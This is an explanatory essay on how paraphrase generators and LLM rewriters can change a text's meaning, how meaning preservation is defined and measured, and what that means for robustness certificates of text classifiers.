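# Changes of meaning in machine-generated paraphrases, and what they do to robustness certificates for text

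## Paraphrase generators, perturbation sets and certificates

A paraphrase puts the meaning of a text into other words. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which have no words in common. Texts can also share nearly all their words and differ in meaning. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do", for example, reverses the advice. A paraphrase generator is a model that takes a text, the source, and returns a rewording intended to keep the source's meaning. Developers use such models to make extra training data, and testers use them to find out whether other software reacts to a change of wording when only a change of meaning should matter.

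Some researchers go further than testing. They collect rewordings of a sentence into a set and prove mathematically that a text classifier gives the same answer on the whole set, and this proof is called a certificate. For example, a classifier that flags reports of adverse reactions to a medicine should not flag "The patient took two tablets on Monday and did not vomit" or any faithful rewording of it.

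### How generators produce a rewording

Early paraphrase generators were rule-based, applying hand-written patterns or replacing words with synonyms from a thesaurus. Zhou and Bhat (2021) write in *Paraphrase Generation* that the patterns require a lot of manual work and the thesaurus method produces little variety. Neural networks have largely replaced both.

In a sequence-to-sequence model, an encoder turns the source text into vectors (lists of numbers) that represent each word in its context. A decoder then produces the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using those vectors and the tokens it has already produced. Developers train the model on pairs of sentences that count as paraphrases, adjusting its parameters to maximize the probability of the second sentence given the first.

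The pairs come from varied sources. The question site Quora released about 400,000 pairs of possibly duplicate questions, of which annotators marked about 150,000 as paraphrases. Each picture in the MSCOCO image collection has captions by five people, which researchers treat as paraphrases of each other. ParaNMT contains more than 50 million pairs, made by machine-translating the Czech side of a Czech–English corpus into English and pairing each translation with the original English side. The usual training objective does not measure meaning, so the model learns whatever relation holds between the two halves of its pairs. Because copying the source is easiest, some developers also block the decoder from reusing the source's words.

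Round-trip translation needs no paraphrase pairs at all. One translation system takes the sentence into a second language, the pivot, and another brings it back. Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Principled Paraphrase Generation with Parallel Corpora*, write the probability of getting paraphrase p from source s as a sum over all pivot translations y:

P(p | s) = Σ_y P(y | s) · P(p | y)

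By Bayes' rule this equals

P(p) · Σ_y P(y | s) · P(y | p) / P(y)

that is, how common p is in itself, multiplied by a similarity score. The score is high when s and p have probable translations in common, which sounds like a reasonable test of sameness. The trouble is that a single shared translation can be enough. "He will go to school" becomes "Irá a la escuela" in Spanish, where the sentence has no subject pronoun and so no gender. "She will go to school" has the same translation. The return trip can therefore yield "she" for "he", and each of the two translations is correct taken alone.

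Researchers still use the method, often on the assumption that meaning survives the trip. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, sent AI-written sentences from English to Japanese and back with the translation model NLLB-200. They wanted to separate the style of the text from its content, and they treated the content as fixed. They chose Japanese because pivots unrelated to English tend to give more varied paraphrases. (Japanese, like Spanish, often leaves out the subject.)

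An LLM rewriter is an instruction-following large language model that a user asks to rephrase, simplify or edit a text. It needs no training specific to paraphrase, so the user specifies the task entirely in the prompt, and prompts vary considerably in detail. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, prompted the open chatbot Vicuna with "Rephrase this sentence 5 times", followed by the sentence. For "How long will I be contagious?", the outputs included "How many years will I be contagious?", which presupposes an answer in years, and "Will I be contagious for long?", which asks for a yes or a no.

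*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, used one of the more careful methods of paraphrasing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded the problems, following a prompt that told it to keep every number, add or remove no constraints, entities or units, and ask for the same final quantity. A program then compared the numbers in the output with those in the source and repeated the request whenever they differed. Because the program checked only numbers, it would miss other changes of meaning, such as a dropped "not".

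Developers can also combine the approaches and fine-tune a language model on paraphrase pairs. *VWEN* (2026) does this with a small model for Vietnamese. Before fine-tuning, the base model sometimes copied its input and sometimes answered a question instead of rewording it, in one case with a false answer.

### Decoding

All these generators produce text token by token. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Beam search extends each of the k most probable partial sentences by one token and keeps the k most probable results (Ormazabal and colleagues used k = 5). Both rules are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

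Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares it to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into one piece per word, with each piece as long as the word's probability. A setting called temperature, T, resizes the pieces before the throw by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

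Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has written "The patient took two tablets on Monday and", and gives probability 0.9 to "did", which begins "did not vomit", and 0.1 to "vomited". At temperature T = 1, the model wrongly chooses "vomited" in one output in ten. The rate falls to about one in eighty at T = 0.5 and rises to one in four at T = 2.

Most systems that sample also discard improbable tokens first. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, as *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. Systems discard improbable tokens because the risk of picking an implausible one grows with the length of the text. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and everything after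 it builds on the mistake. But a token that changes the meaning can be probable enough to survive the cut. In the invented example, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps "vomited" because "did" alone has a probability of only 0.9.

Beam search suits tasks where the input largely determines the output, such as translation, but conversational systems have mostly abandoned it. An LLM rewriter therefore usually samples, so two runs of the same prompt on the same sentence can give different sets of rewordings.

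### Embeddings and perturbation sets

A text classifier f maps a text to a label. In the systems that Casadio and colleagues verify, f is the composition N∘E. The embedding E maps a sentence to a vector of m numbers, which is a point in an m-dimensional space, and a small network N then assigns a class to that point. Ideally, sentences with similar meanings land close together, but in practice distance matches meaning only roughly. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may get a high similarity score. Also, most points in the space are not the embedding of any sentence.

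The perturbation set S(x) is the set of variants of an input x on which the classifier must give the same answer. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, informally describe it as the examples that count as equivalent to x. For images, a convenient choice is all pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. Text has no equally simple choice, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) attributes this to text's discrete tokens. For example, the word "not" can't be changed by a small amount.

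One can still build S(x) by rule. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gave each word a short list of permitted replacements, drawn from its nearest neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart. A language model filtered out nonsensical replacements. S(x) then consists of every combination of original words and replacements. With two replacements for each word, even the eleven-word sentence about the patient would have 3^11 = 177,147 variants. For the film reviews in the study, the median number of variants was 10^31.

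These sets are enormous but narrow. Every member has the same number of words as the source, in the same order, so the sets exclude "On Monday the patient took two tablets". Casadio and colleagues give an example where this matters. A chatbot may be legally required to disclose that it is a machine, and people ask whether it is one with questions like "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?". Swapping in synonyms can't turn one of these questions into the other, and nobody can list every form of the question in advance.

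Hence the appeal of a generator. Where a set is too hard to define by formula, Wong and Kolter propose to train a generator g on pairs of original and altered examples, and to define

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Here the vector z selects one variation, and the bound ε limits how large that variation can be. Their experiments use images, and the variations include changes of lighting. They require the set to contain a close approximation of each real variant and, in a probabilistic version, real variants to be likely. Neither condition restricts what else the set can contain.

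The usual, cruder procedure for text is to generate n rewordings of x and add them to the perturbation set. Alkaeed and colleagues generated ten candidate rewordings for each of 200 medical questions, but checked whether each one kept the clinical meaning before using it to test a model.

### Certificates

A certificate for f at x is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x). Jia and colleagues set a slightly stronger requirement, that f give every member of S(x) the correct label. They define the correct label of each member as that of x, so the two requirements are equivalent whenever f classifies x correctly.

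If S(x) is a list of ten sentences, we can prove robustness by running the classifier on each one. When the set is too large to check this way, the proof needs more mathematics. For word substitutions, Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation. At each position in the sentence, they take the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the permitted words. They then compute, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on the value each unit of the network could take for any input in those boxes. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case these bounds allow, the classifier is proven correct on all 10^31 variants. The bounds are conservative, so a failed attempt does not show that any variant is misclassified.

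Casadio and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole sentences. They embed the source and n variants of it, including rewordings from Vicuna, and enclose the n + 1 points in a box, which they may rotate for a tighter fit. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that N gives one class throughout the box. Unlike a check of the list, such a proof also covers any unseen sentence whose embedding falls inside the box.

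This kind of problem has become a standard test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that includes the safeNLP benchmark, which uses boxes around embedded sentence variants. Each problem's specification describes a counterexample, here a point in the box that the network assigns to a different class, and the verifier proves the property by showing that no such point exists.

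Other certificates are statistical. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words at random many times and derives a guarantee from the distribution of the classifier's answers. In the notation of *CluCERT* (2025), a later method of this kind, T(w) is a random variant of the text w, and the smoothed classifier g(w) returns the label that the original classifier f is most likely to give T(w). Sampling only estimates this probability, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99%. The guarantee also applies to g, which can disagree with f. The method needs only the model's outputs, which made it practical for large models such as BERT at a time when interval methods were not.

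Whichever method is used, someone has to decide what goes into S(x). *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) requires users to declare two finite lists of edits in advance, one of edits that keep the meaning, such as synonyms, and one of edits that change it, such as negation or a different quantity. When a generator fills S(x), there is no list of meaning-changing edits, and whatever the generator returns is included as a rewording unless someone checks it.

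For the sentence about the patient, a generator might return:

- "On Monday the patient took two tablets and had no vomiting."
- "The patient took two tablets on Monday and vomited."

The sentence with "no vomiting" keeps the source's meaning, so the classifier should leave both unflagged. The sentence with "vomited" has lost the "not" and reports an adverse reaction, so the classifier should flag it. But if S(x) contains both rewordings, a certificate requires the classifier to give them the same label. How often do generators change the meaning, by dropping a "not" or in some other way, and what is a certificate worth if S(x) contains such rewordings?

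## What it means for a paraphrase to keep the meaning

Counting changes of meaning requires a test of whether two texts mean the same thing, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature and finds 25 tasks that count as paraphrasing, from simplifying a text to dodging a question. Some require exactly the same meaning and others only a similar one. Three tests matter here: whether the source and the output entail each other, whether they have the same correct label, and whether they serve the same intent. A pair of sentences can pass one of these tests and fail another.

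### Three tests that come apart

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. The strict test for a paraphrase is mutual entailment, which requires the source and the output to entail each other. For example, "On Monday the patient took two tablets and had no vomiting" passes as a paraphrase of "The patient took two tablets on Monday and did not vomit", because nobody could consistently accept one and reject the other.

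The label test depends on a task. If y(x) is the correct label of a text x, a rewording x′ passes when y(x′) = y(x), whatever else has changed. According to Gohsen and colleagues, data augmentation relies on this test because developers rewrite labelled examples in ways that leave the labels valid. A label-changing member of a perturbation set is a text that fails the test.

The intent test concerns what the speaker wants to achieve. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen, 2024) mentions the pair "Close the door please" and "There is air flow". Someone sitting in a draught could say either to get the door closed, but neither entails the other.

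Two texts can also have the same literal meaning but differ in intent. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) reports that a crowdworker, asked for a sentence with the same meaning, reworded "Break a leg!" as "Fracture a leg!". The rewording keeps the literal instruction but is no longer a way to wish an actor luck. A model trained to recognize entailment still accepted the pair.

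Mutual entailment guarantees that two texts have the same label if the label depends only on what the text states, as it does for adverse reactions, but not if it also depends on tone. *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* (Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues, 2021) flags pairs that agree in meaning but differ in style, for instance because one contains a profanity. If the task is to classify offensive language, the two texts in such a pair can have different correct labels.

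Gohsen and colleagues accept "I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one" as a paraphrase of "This was a bland dish" because it still conveys the speaker's intended point. But the rewording could be true of a good dish, so it does not entail the original. Such a rewording is meant to present a negative remark positively, so its correct label in sentiment classification may change too.

A question is neither true nor false, so it cannot entail anything in the ordinary sense. A question and its paraphrase can be compared by their possible answers instead. For example, "Three days" answers "How long will I be contagious?" but does not fit Vicuna's rewording, "How many years will I be contagious?"

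### Omissions, additions and alterations

Checking entailment in each direction also shows what kind of error a generator has made. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used this to check programs that turn database entries into sentences. In their example, the entries list Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area. The program generated "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." This sentence does not entail that Blue Spice is a pub, so the program omitted a fact. The entries do not entail that you can bring kids, so the program also added an unsupported claim.

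For a paraphrase, the source takes the place of the database entries:

- In an omission, the source entails the output but the output does not entail the source.
- In an addition, the output entails the source but the source does not entail the output.
- In an alteration, neither entails the other.

The table applies this to five rewordings of "The patient took two tablets on Monday and did not vomit". The last column is about a classifier that flags reports of adverse reactions and should not flag the source sentence.

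| Output | Source entails output | Output entails source | Type | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday the patient took two tablets and had no vomiting. | yes | yes | faithful | kept |
| The patient took two tablets on Monday. | yes | no | omission | kept |
| The patient took two tablets on Monday, did not vomit and developed a rash. | no | yes | addition | changed |
| The patient took three tablets on Monday and did not vomit. | no | no | alteration | kept |
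| The patient took two tablets on Monday and vomited. | no | no | alteration | changed |

In the row with three tablets, "two" is taken to mean exactly two, as it normally does in a medical record. If it meant at least two, anyone who took three tablets would also have taken two, so the output would entail the source.

The type of error does not determine whether the label changes. Only one of the two alterations changes it, and an omission can change it too. If the source had mentioned the rash, a generator that left it out would have turned a report of an adverse reaction into a report of none. The effect also depends on the task. For a second classifier that checks whether patients took the prescribed two tablets, "three tablets" changes the label but "vomited" does not.

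When entailment fails in both directions, the paraphrase may or may not contradict the source. "Vomited" contradicts it, but the sentence about Blue Spice doesn't, since a pub may admit children; that sentence has lost one fact and gained another. MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, distinguish seven relations between expressions, defined by analogy with sets. Equivalence, forward entailment and reverse entailment correspond to a faithful paraphrase, an omission and an addition. Negation and alternation are two kinds of incompatibility. In negation, exactly one of the two expressions applies, as with "vomited" and "did not vomit". In alternation, at most one applies, and possibly neither, as with exactly two tablets and exactly three. In cover, at least one applies and both may, as with "animal" and "nonhuman". All remaining cases are independence, including the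 Blue Spice sentence.

Studies of hallucination, or fluent output that the source does not support, make a similar distinction. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which go beyond it. "Vomited" would be intrinsic and the rash extrinsic. Bhamidipati, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the word more broadly in *Maha Bhaashya at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, counting any paraphrase that is not equivalent to its source as a hallucination, even if it only omits something. Two hallucination rates therefore can't be compared without knowing whether each includes omissions.

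### Deletions that add information

Omissions can usually be identified by looking for missing words. MacCartney and Manning treat a deletion, by default, as a step to a weaker claim, as when "red car" becomes "car". Under "no" or "not", the direction reverses, and deleting a word makes the claim stronger. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) explains that negation creates a context in which claims about a general term entail claims about a more specific one. If there are no cookies, there are no chocolate cookies, but there may be other cookies even if there are no chocolate ones.

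Suppose a source contains "The patient had no severe vomiting" and the generator returns "The patient had no vomiting". Removing the word makes the claim stronger, because the output also rules out mild vomiting, which the source left open. The output entails the source, but the source does not entail the output, so this is an addition by the definitions above. If the generator instead inserts "severe" into "The patient had no vomiting", the change is an omission, even though the output is longer.

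In an example from MacCartney and Manning, "Nobody can enter without a valid passport" entails "Nobody can enter without a passport". "Nobody" and "without" each reverse the direction of entailment, and the two reversals cancel out, so deleting "valid" again produces a weaker claim.

A few adjectives follow neither pattern. A former student is not a student, so deleting "former" produces a description incompatible with the original. An alleged spy may or may not be a spy, so deleting "alleged" produces a claim independent of the original. That deletion also makes the text more certain, though whether certainty is part of the meaning is a separate question.

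Semanticists do not agree on which words reverse entailment, which makes it hard to handle all this with a list. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, points to unsettled debates about "only" and "many". Choi also labelled 200 sentences by hand and compared the labels with those from a rule-based program. They differed on 25 sentences, and Choi attributes about ten of these differences to words whose classification is in dispute. In the manual labels, "only" is marked as a reversing word four times and as a non-reversing word three times.

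### Similar is not the same

Entailment is hard to check, so researchers often measure similarity instead. A high similarity score does not show that two sentences pass any of the three tests. The Adversarial Paraphrasing Task study reports scores from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two texts are, usually between about −2.2 and 1.1. "Treatment successful" and a full-sentence version of the same statement scored −0.871, while "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!" scored 0.408.

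Human ratings of similarity have the same weakness. For *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a paraphrase detection benchmark, two annotators reviewed sentence pairs that earlier raters had scored 4 to 5 out of 5 for similarity. The two agreed that some pairs with the full score were not paraphrases and that some with lower scores were.

This matters for classifiers because two very similar sentences, such as the ones with "did not vomit" and "vomited", can belong to different classes. In Casadio and colleagues' work, one rewording of the robot question ended up in a different class from its source.

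### How strict to be

A test of mutual entailment would exclude many of the pairs that people call paraphrases. *Quantitative Evaluation of Alternative Translations* (Chang, Pyysalo and colleagues, 2021) reports counts for part of the Finnish corpus by Kanerva and colleagues. The pairs come from independent Finnish subtitles for the same films and television episodes. Annotators gave the top label only if either text could replace the other in every context they could reasonably imagine. Of 34,561 naturally occurring pairs, 8,578 (about a quarter) met this standard, and another 963 did so apart from a difference in style. Nearly all the rest were paraphrases only in their context, or had a smaller defect, such as a detail present on one side only. The annotators had skipped trivial pairs, such as those that differed only by a simple change of word order, so exact paraphrases are probably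 more common in ordinary text than these counts suggest.

Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, conclude that the strict standard is wrong for ordinary language. They call texts that convey approximately the same meaning in different words "quasi-paraphrases", deliberately ignoring fine distinctions. For example, a school may say that its buses "seat", "cram in" or "might accommodate" 40 students, and all three versions count as quasi-paraphrases.

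They list 25 operations that produce such pairs. Some, like changing active to passive, normally preserve the meaning exactly. Others are much looser:

- Changing the modality turns "Google must buy YouTube" into "Google bought YouTube".
- Semantic implication turns "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" into "Google bought YouTube".
- Approximate numerical equivalence turns "at least 23" soldiers killed into "about 25".

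Bhagat and Hovy tested each operation on ten sentences, and two annotators judged whether the results were paraphrases. The annotators accepted 80% of the changes of modality, 70% of the semantic implications and 95% of the approximate numbers. But mutual entailment fails in all three examples above, and the two Google examples change the label for a classifier that identifies completed takeovers. In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Instructions on Paraphrase Generation*, Vahtola, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 apply the 25 operations. They remark that including changes of modality in the list seems odd, since going from "finds" to "can find" can alter the meaning.

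The Adversarial Paraphrasing Task takes the opposite view, that two sentences are paraphrases if and only if each entails the other. On this view, the meaning of a statement consists in what follows from it and what it follows from, so sentences with the same meaning must entail, and be entailed by, the same statements. Crowdworkers were paid up to a dollar per sentence to rewrite sentences so that they were equivalent in this sense but worded as differently as possible. The entailment model accepted 3,232 of their 5,007 attempts (65%), so by the model's measure, people paid to meet the strict standard missed it about a third of the time.

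That judgement was not always right, and one disputed case points to a difficulty in the definition. The model rejected a pair in which "Fort Lauderdale" had become "Fort Lauderdale, Florida". Anyone who knows where the city is will accept both sentences or neither, but logically the second adds information. Whether one text entails another therefore depends on what we assume the reader knows. When Bhagat and Hovy analysed a sample from a corpus of paraphrased news sentences, 32% of the changes relied on such outside knowledge, as when "the government" becomes "Bush".

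A third view is that the standard depends on how the paraphrase will be used. Bhagat and Hovy expect different paraphrases to be useful in different applications. Kanerva and colleagues include a flag in their labels for minor deviations, such as "this" for "that" or a change of tense. They advise that a search engine can treat the flagged pairs as full paraphrases, but a system that rewrites text should treat them as non-paraphrases.

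The task-relative view suits a certificate best, because a certificate requires one label for the whole perturbation set and the label test checks exactly this. The drawback is that someone who understands the task has to label the outputs. Mutual entailment can be checked without knowing the task, and it is enough to preserve the label wherever the label depends only on what the text states. But it lowers coverage by also excluding harmless variants, such as "three tablets" in the adverse-reaction task. The quasi-paraphrase standard has neither advantage, because it accepts "Google bought YouTube" as a rewording of "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" whatever the classifier is for.

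### When people disagree

All three tests presuppose a right answer, but people disagree about many pairs. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 500 question pairs from Quora, in which the same four annotators rated every pair from −5 to 5. Their ratings for "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" were −1, −3, 5 and 4.

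Detailed instructions have not removed the disagreement. Kanerva and colleagues gave their annotators a 17-page manual and held daily meetings about difficult cases. The agreement between pairs of annotators was nevertheless only 0.41 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a similar scale, the four annotators of Vahtola and colleagues reached 0.53 for the plain question of whether two sentences were paraphrases. Two of them sometimes called a pair "not paraphrases" and also rated it as a paraphrase in some contexts, for example when "the driver accelerated" became "the car accelerated". (Annotators also split in SHROOM, the shared task for which Bhamidipati and colleagues built their system.)

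Annotators can disagree about what counts as a paraphrase without being careless. Wegmann and colleagues asked trained crowdworkers whether hosts in news interviews had paraphrased any part of what their guests said. Agreement was low, between 0.19 and 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance. But when the researchers inspected 100 of the individual judgements, they found 90% at least plausible. In one exchange, a guest says that maybe the money will help, and the host answers, "It can't hurt, let's put it that way." Nine of 20 annotators called this a paraphrase. The host may be agreeing that the money will help or hinting that it won't. Judging long turns of dialogue is harder than comparing two isolated sentences, so the low agreement would not apply directly to the output of a paraphrase generator.

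Words that reverse entailment do not seem to cause the disagreement between annotators either. Choi compared almost 30,000 sentence pairs from two standard entailment datasets, each with five human labels. Annotators agreed slightly more when the second sentence contained a negation or a similar word, but the difference was too small to matter. In the case examined in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), much of the disagreement reflected stable differences in how annotators interpreted the texts. Collecting more votes would give a more precise estimate of such a split but would not resolve it.

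"Vomited" is still clearly not a paraphrase of "did not vomit". But for pairs like the one about aliens, there may be no correct answer about whether the meaning changed, and any reported rate of meaning changes depends partly on how the researchers count them. The label test can settle some of these pairs. People who disagree about whether an alien craft is close enough to an alien can still agree that both questions belong under "extraterrestrial life". But if the task is to decide whether the host agrees with the guest about the money, the annotators' dispute about the meaning is also a dispute about the label.

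## How often paraphrase generators change the meaning

Published rates of changed meaning range from zero to about one output in five. In the two largest studies in which people judged LLM paraphrases, about 8% and 15% of the paraphrases changed the meaning. All the human judgements concern models released by 2025, which newer models have surpassed, so these figures are best read as describing older models. The rates published in 2026 come from studies in which one language model judged the output of another.

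### Trained paraphrasers and round-trip translation

Chatbots that carry out requests need many phrasings of each request as training data, and developers often generate them with sequence-to-sequence paraphrasers. In *Error Types in Transformer-Based Paraphrasing Models*, Berro, Benatallah and colleagues (2024) classified the mistakes these models make. They published 5,880 outputs labelled with error types and explanations, and trained a model to assign the labels automatically. Some of the errors, such as repetition ("Book me me a flight") and faulty grammar, can leave the meaning intact, so the share of outputs with errors doesn't measure how often the meaning changes.

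Round-trip translation raises a similar counting problem. In *Investigating the use of Paraphrase Generation for Question Reformulation*, Ferguson, Guillou and colleagues (2022) worked with FRANK, a question-answering system that can parse only certain forms of question. It can parse "What will be the population of France in 2028?" but not "How many people will be living in France in 2028?" They hoped a paraphrase generator would turn questions FRANK can't parse into ones it can. They tried translating questions through German, French, Hindi, Russian and Chinese, and also tried SEPARATOR, a trained model that encodes meaning and form separately.

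The lead author sorted the outputs for 100 short questions and 100 longer, two-part ones. An output was "adequate" if it captured the intention of the source, "inadequate" if it did not, and "trivial" if it was a copy or near-copy. Even the best generators produced adequate paraphrases less than half the time. Not all of the other outputs changed the meaning. The translation systems often returned the question as it was, and some outputs counted as inadequate only because they were not fluent. SEPARATOR rarely copied but produced more inadequate paraphrases, and round-trip translation through Hindi rarely produced an adequate one.

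In a sample of 608 short questions from the same dataset, about two thirds of the paraphrases written by crowdworkers also contained some error. For example, one changed "Cuban Missile Crisis" to "Cuban Rocket Emergency".

### LLMs asked for a particular kind of change

Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 for ten kinds of change, such as a different word order, and had student annotators judge 500 outputs. The model failed to make the requested change in about 40% of them, and 17% of these failures changed the meaning. That is about 34 outputs, or 7% of the 500, not counting any successful outputs that also changed the meaning. One of the ten kinds, "addition/deletion", makes such changes likely. When asked for it, the model inserted "on June 10" into a sentence about an advertisement, though the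 original sentence gave no date.

Vahtola and colleagues had GPT-4 apply the 25 paraphrase operations of Bhagat and Hovy and collected 25 sentence pairs for each, 625 in all. Four annotators judged every pair and, on average, found that 15.3% were not paraphrases. The failures were concentrated in a few operations. Replacing an action with the person who performs it turned "I love teaching" into "I love teacher". Removing repetition turned "The cat chased the mouse and the dog chased the squirrel" into a sentence ending "and the dog did, too", so that the dog chases the mouse instead of the squirrel. For three of the hardest operations, the researchers added up to ten more examples to the prompt, but the results did not consistently improve.

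Some of the rejected pairs, like the one about the teacher, are more ungrammatical than unfaithful. On the other hand, GPT-4 wrote both sentences of every pair, so it could choose a source sentence that suited the operation, which a rewriter that gets its text from a user cannot do.

The largest human-judged sample comes from *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 reworded short scenes from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, in five ways, with up to five versions each. Two annotators, with a third to break ties, checked whether each of 4,452 outputs followed the instruction, sounded natural and kept the meaning. In one failure, a candidate "for a software company" became a candidate "from a software company".

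The study reports how many outputs failed and how the failures divide among the three checks. Multiplying the two gives a meaning-change rate. When GPT-4o substituted synonyms, 23.3% of its outputs failed, and 40.7% of those failures were changes of meaning:

0.233 × 0.407 ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

When DeepSeek substituted synonyms, it changed the meaning in 20% of its paraphrases, a higher share than GPT-4o's. Switching between active and passive reversed the order, with 21% for GPT-4o and 11% for DeepSeek. The shares for a more formal style were 2% for GPT-4o and 4% for DeepSeek. Changing prepositions gave about 2% for both, and changing to African American English gave less than 1%. Weighted by the number of paraphrases each model returned, both come to about 8% overall. The shares add up to 100%, so each failed paraphrase seems to be counted under only one heading. A change of meaning in a paraphrase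 listed as unnatural would then go uncounted, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

### Recent rewriters

Some of the largest collections of rewordings have no measured rate of meaning change. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini reword about 53,000 benchmark questions five times each, and left manual checks of the rewordings to future work. They tested 34 language models on these versions and found that, on average, a model changed its answer between versions for 15–30% of the questions.

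Lunardi and colleagues cite two results as evidence that the rewordings kept their meaning, but altered questions could produce both. The first is that answers varied more with each version added. If a rewording asks something else, a different answer to it may be correct. The second is that average accuracy was the same on the first version as on the fifth, which could happen if those two versions are faulty equally often. If each rewording had an 8% chance of changing the question, independently of the others, about 34% of the questions (1 − 0.92⁵) would have at least one altered version among the five.

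In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, Arefin and Hammad (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the collected tweets of 250 Twitter users to make them harder to identify. Two other language models then judged whether each rewrite had kept the context of the original. GPT-4.1 rejected 6 of the 250 rewrites (2.4%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 20 (8.0%).

*AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, includes users' requests and tool documentation reworded by an LLM. For each kind of text, GPT-5.4 rated 50 randomly chosen pairs of original and rewording from 1 to 5, where 2 or less meant the intent had shifted or broken. The hardest texts to reword were the short descriptions of a tool's parameters, in which "standard deviation" might become "variance measure", a different quantity. But none of the 50 pairs of this kind scored 2 or less.

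The table brings the measured rates together. The dates are those of the studies.

| Generator and year | Text | Outputs judged | Judge | Test | Rate of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip translation and SEPARATOR, 2022 (Ferguson and colleagues) | Questions for a database | 200 per generator | One researcher | Captures the intention | No clean rate: under half adequate, the rest partly copies |
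| GPT-3.5, 2024 (Meier and colleagues) | Sentences from a paraphrase corpus | 500 | One student per output | Approximately the same meaning | At least 7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2025 (Vahtola and colleagues) | Sentences written by the model | 625 | Four people | Is a paraphrase | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o, 2025 (Chataigner and colleagues) | Short scenes | Part of 4,452 | Two people and a tiebreaker | Keeps the meaning | About 8% (0–21% by type) |
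| DeepSeek-V3.1, 2025 (Chataigner and colleagues) | The same scenes | Part of 4,452 | Two people and a tiebreaker | Keeps the meaning | About 8% (1–20% by type) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2026 (Arefin and Hammad) | Collected tweets | 250 | GPT-4.1 | Keeps the context | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2026 (Arefin and Hammad) | The same tweets | The same 250 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Keeps the context | 8.0% |
| LLM rewriter, 2026 (*AgentRobustBench*) | Descriptions of tool parameters | 50 | GPT-5.4 | Keeps the intent | 0% |

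### Why the rates differ so much

The rates cannot be used to rank the generators, because the studies differ in almost everything else. The source text alone can change the rate considerably. In the FRANK study, the round trip through French gave adequate results for fewer than half of the crowdsourced questions, many of which were garbled. When the researchers wrote 20 well-formed questions by hand, all 20 outputs were adequate, although some barely differed from the source ("will live" for "will be living"). In a separate comparison of 50 faulty and 50 faultless questions, the faulty ones led to more inadequate outputs, mostly because the outputs kept the bad grammar.

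The prompt also affects how often the meaning changes, since it determines what the model has to reword. Chataigner and colleagues had the same two models reword the same scenes, and the rate of meaning changes still varied from almost nothing to a fifth across prompts. Both models always supplied all five versions when asked for synonyms, changing about a quarter of the text, but GPT-4o usually stopped after one version when asked for new prepositions. The amount of rewording can't be the whole explanation, though, because the formal versions changed nearly as much text as the synonym versions and kept the meaning far more often.

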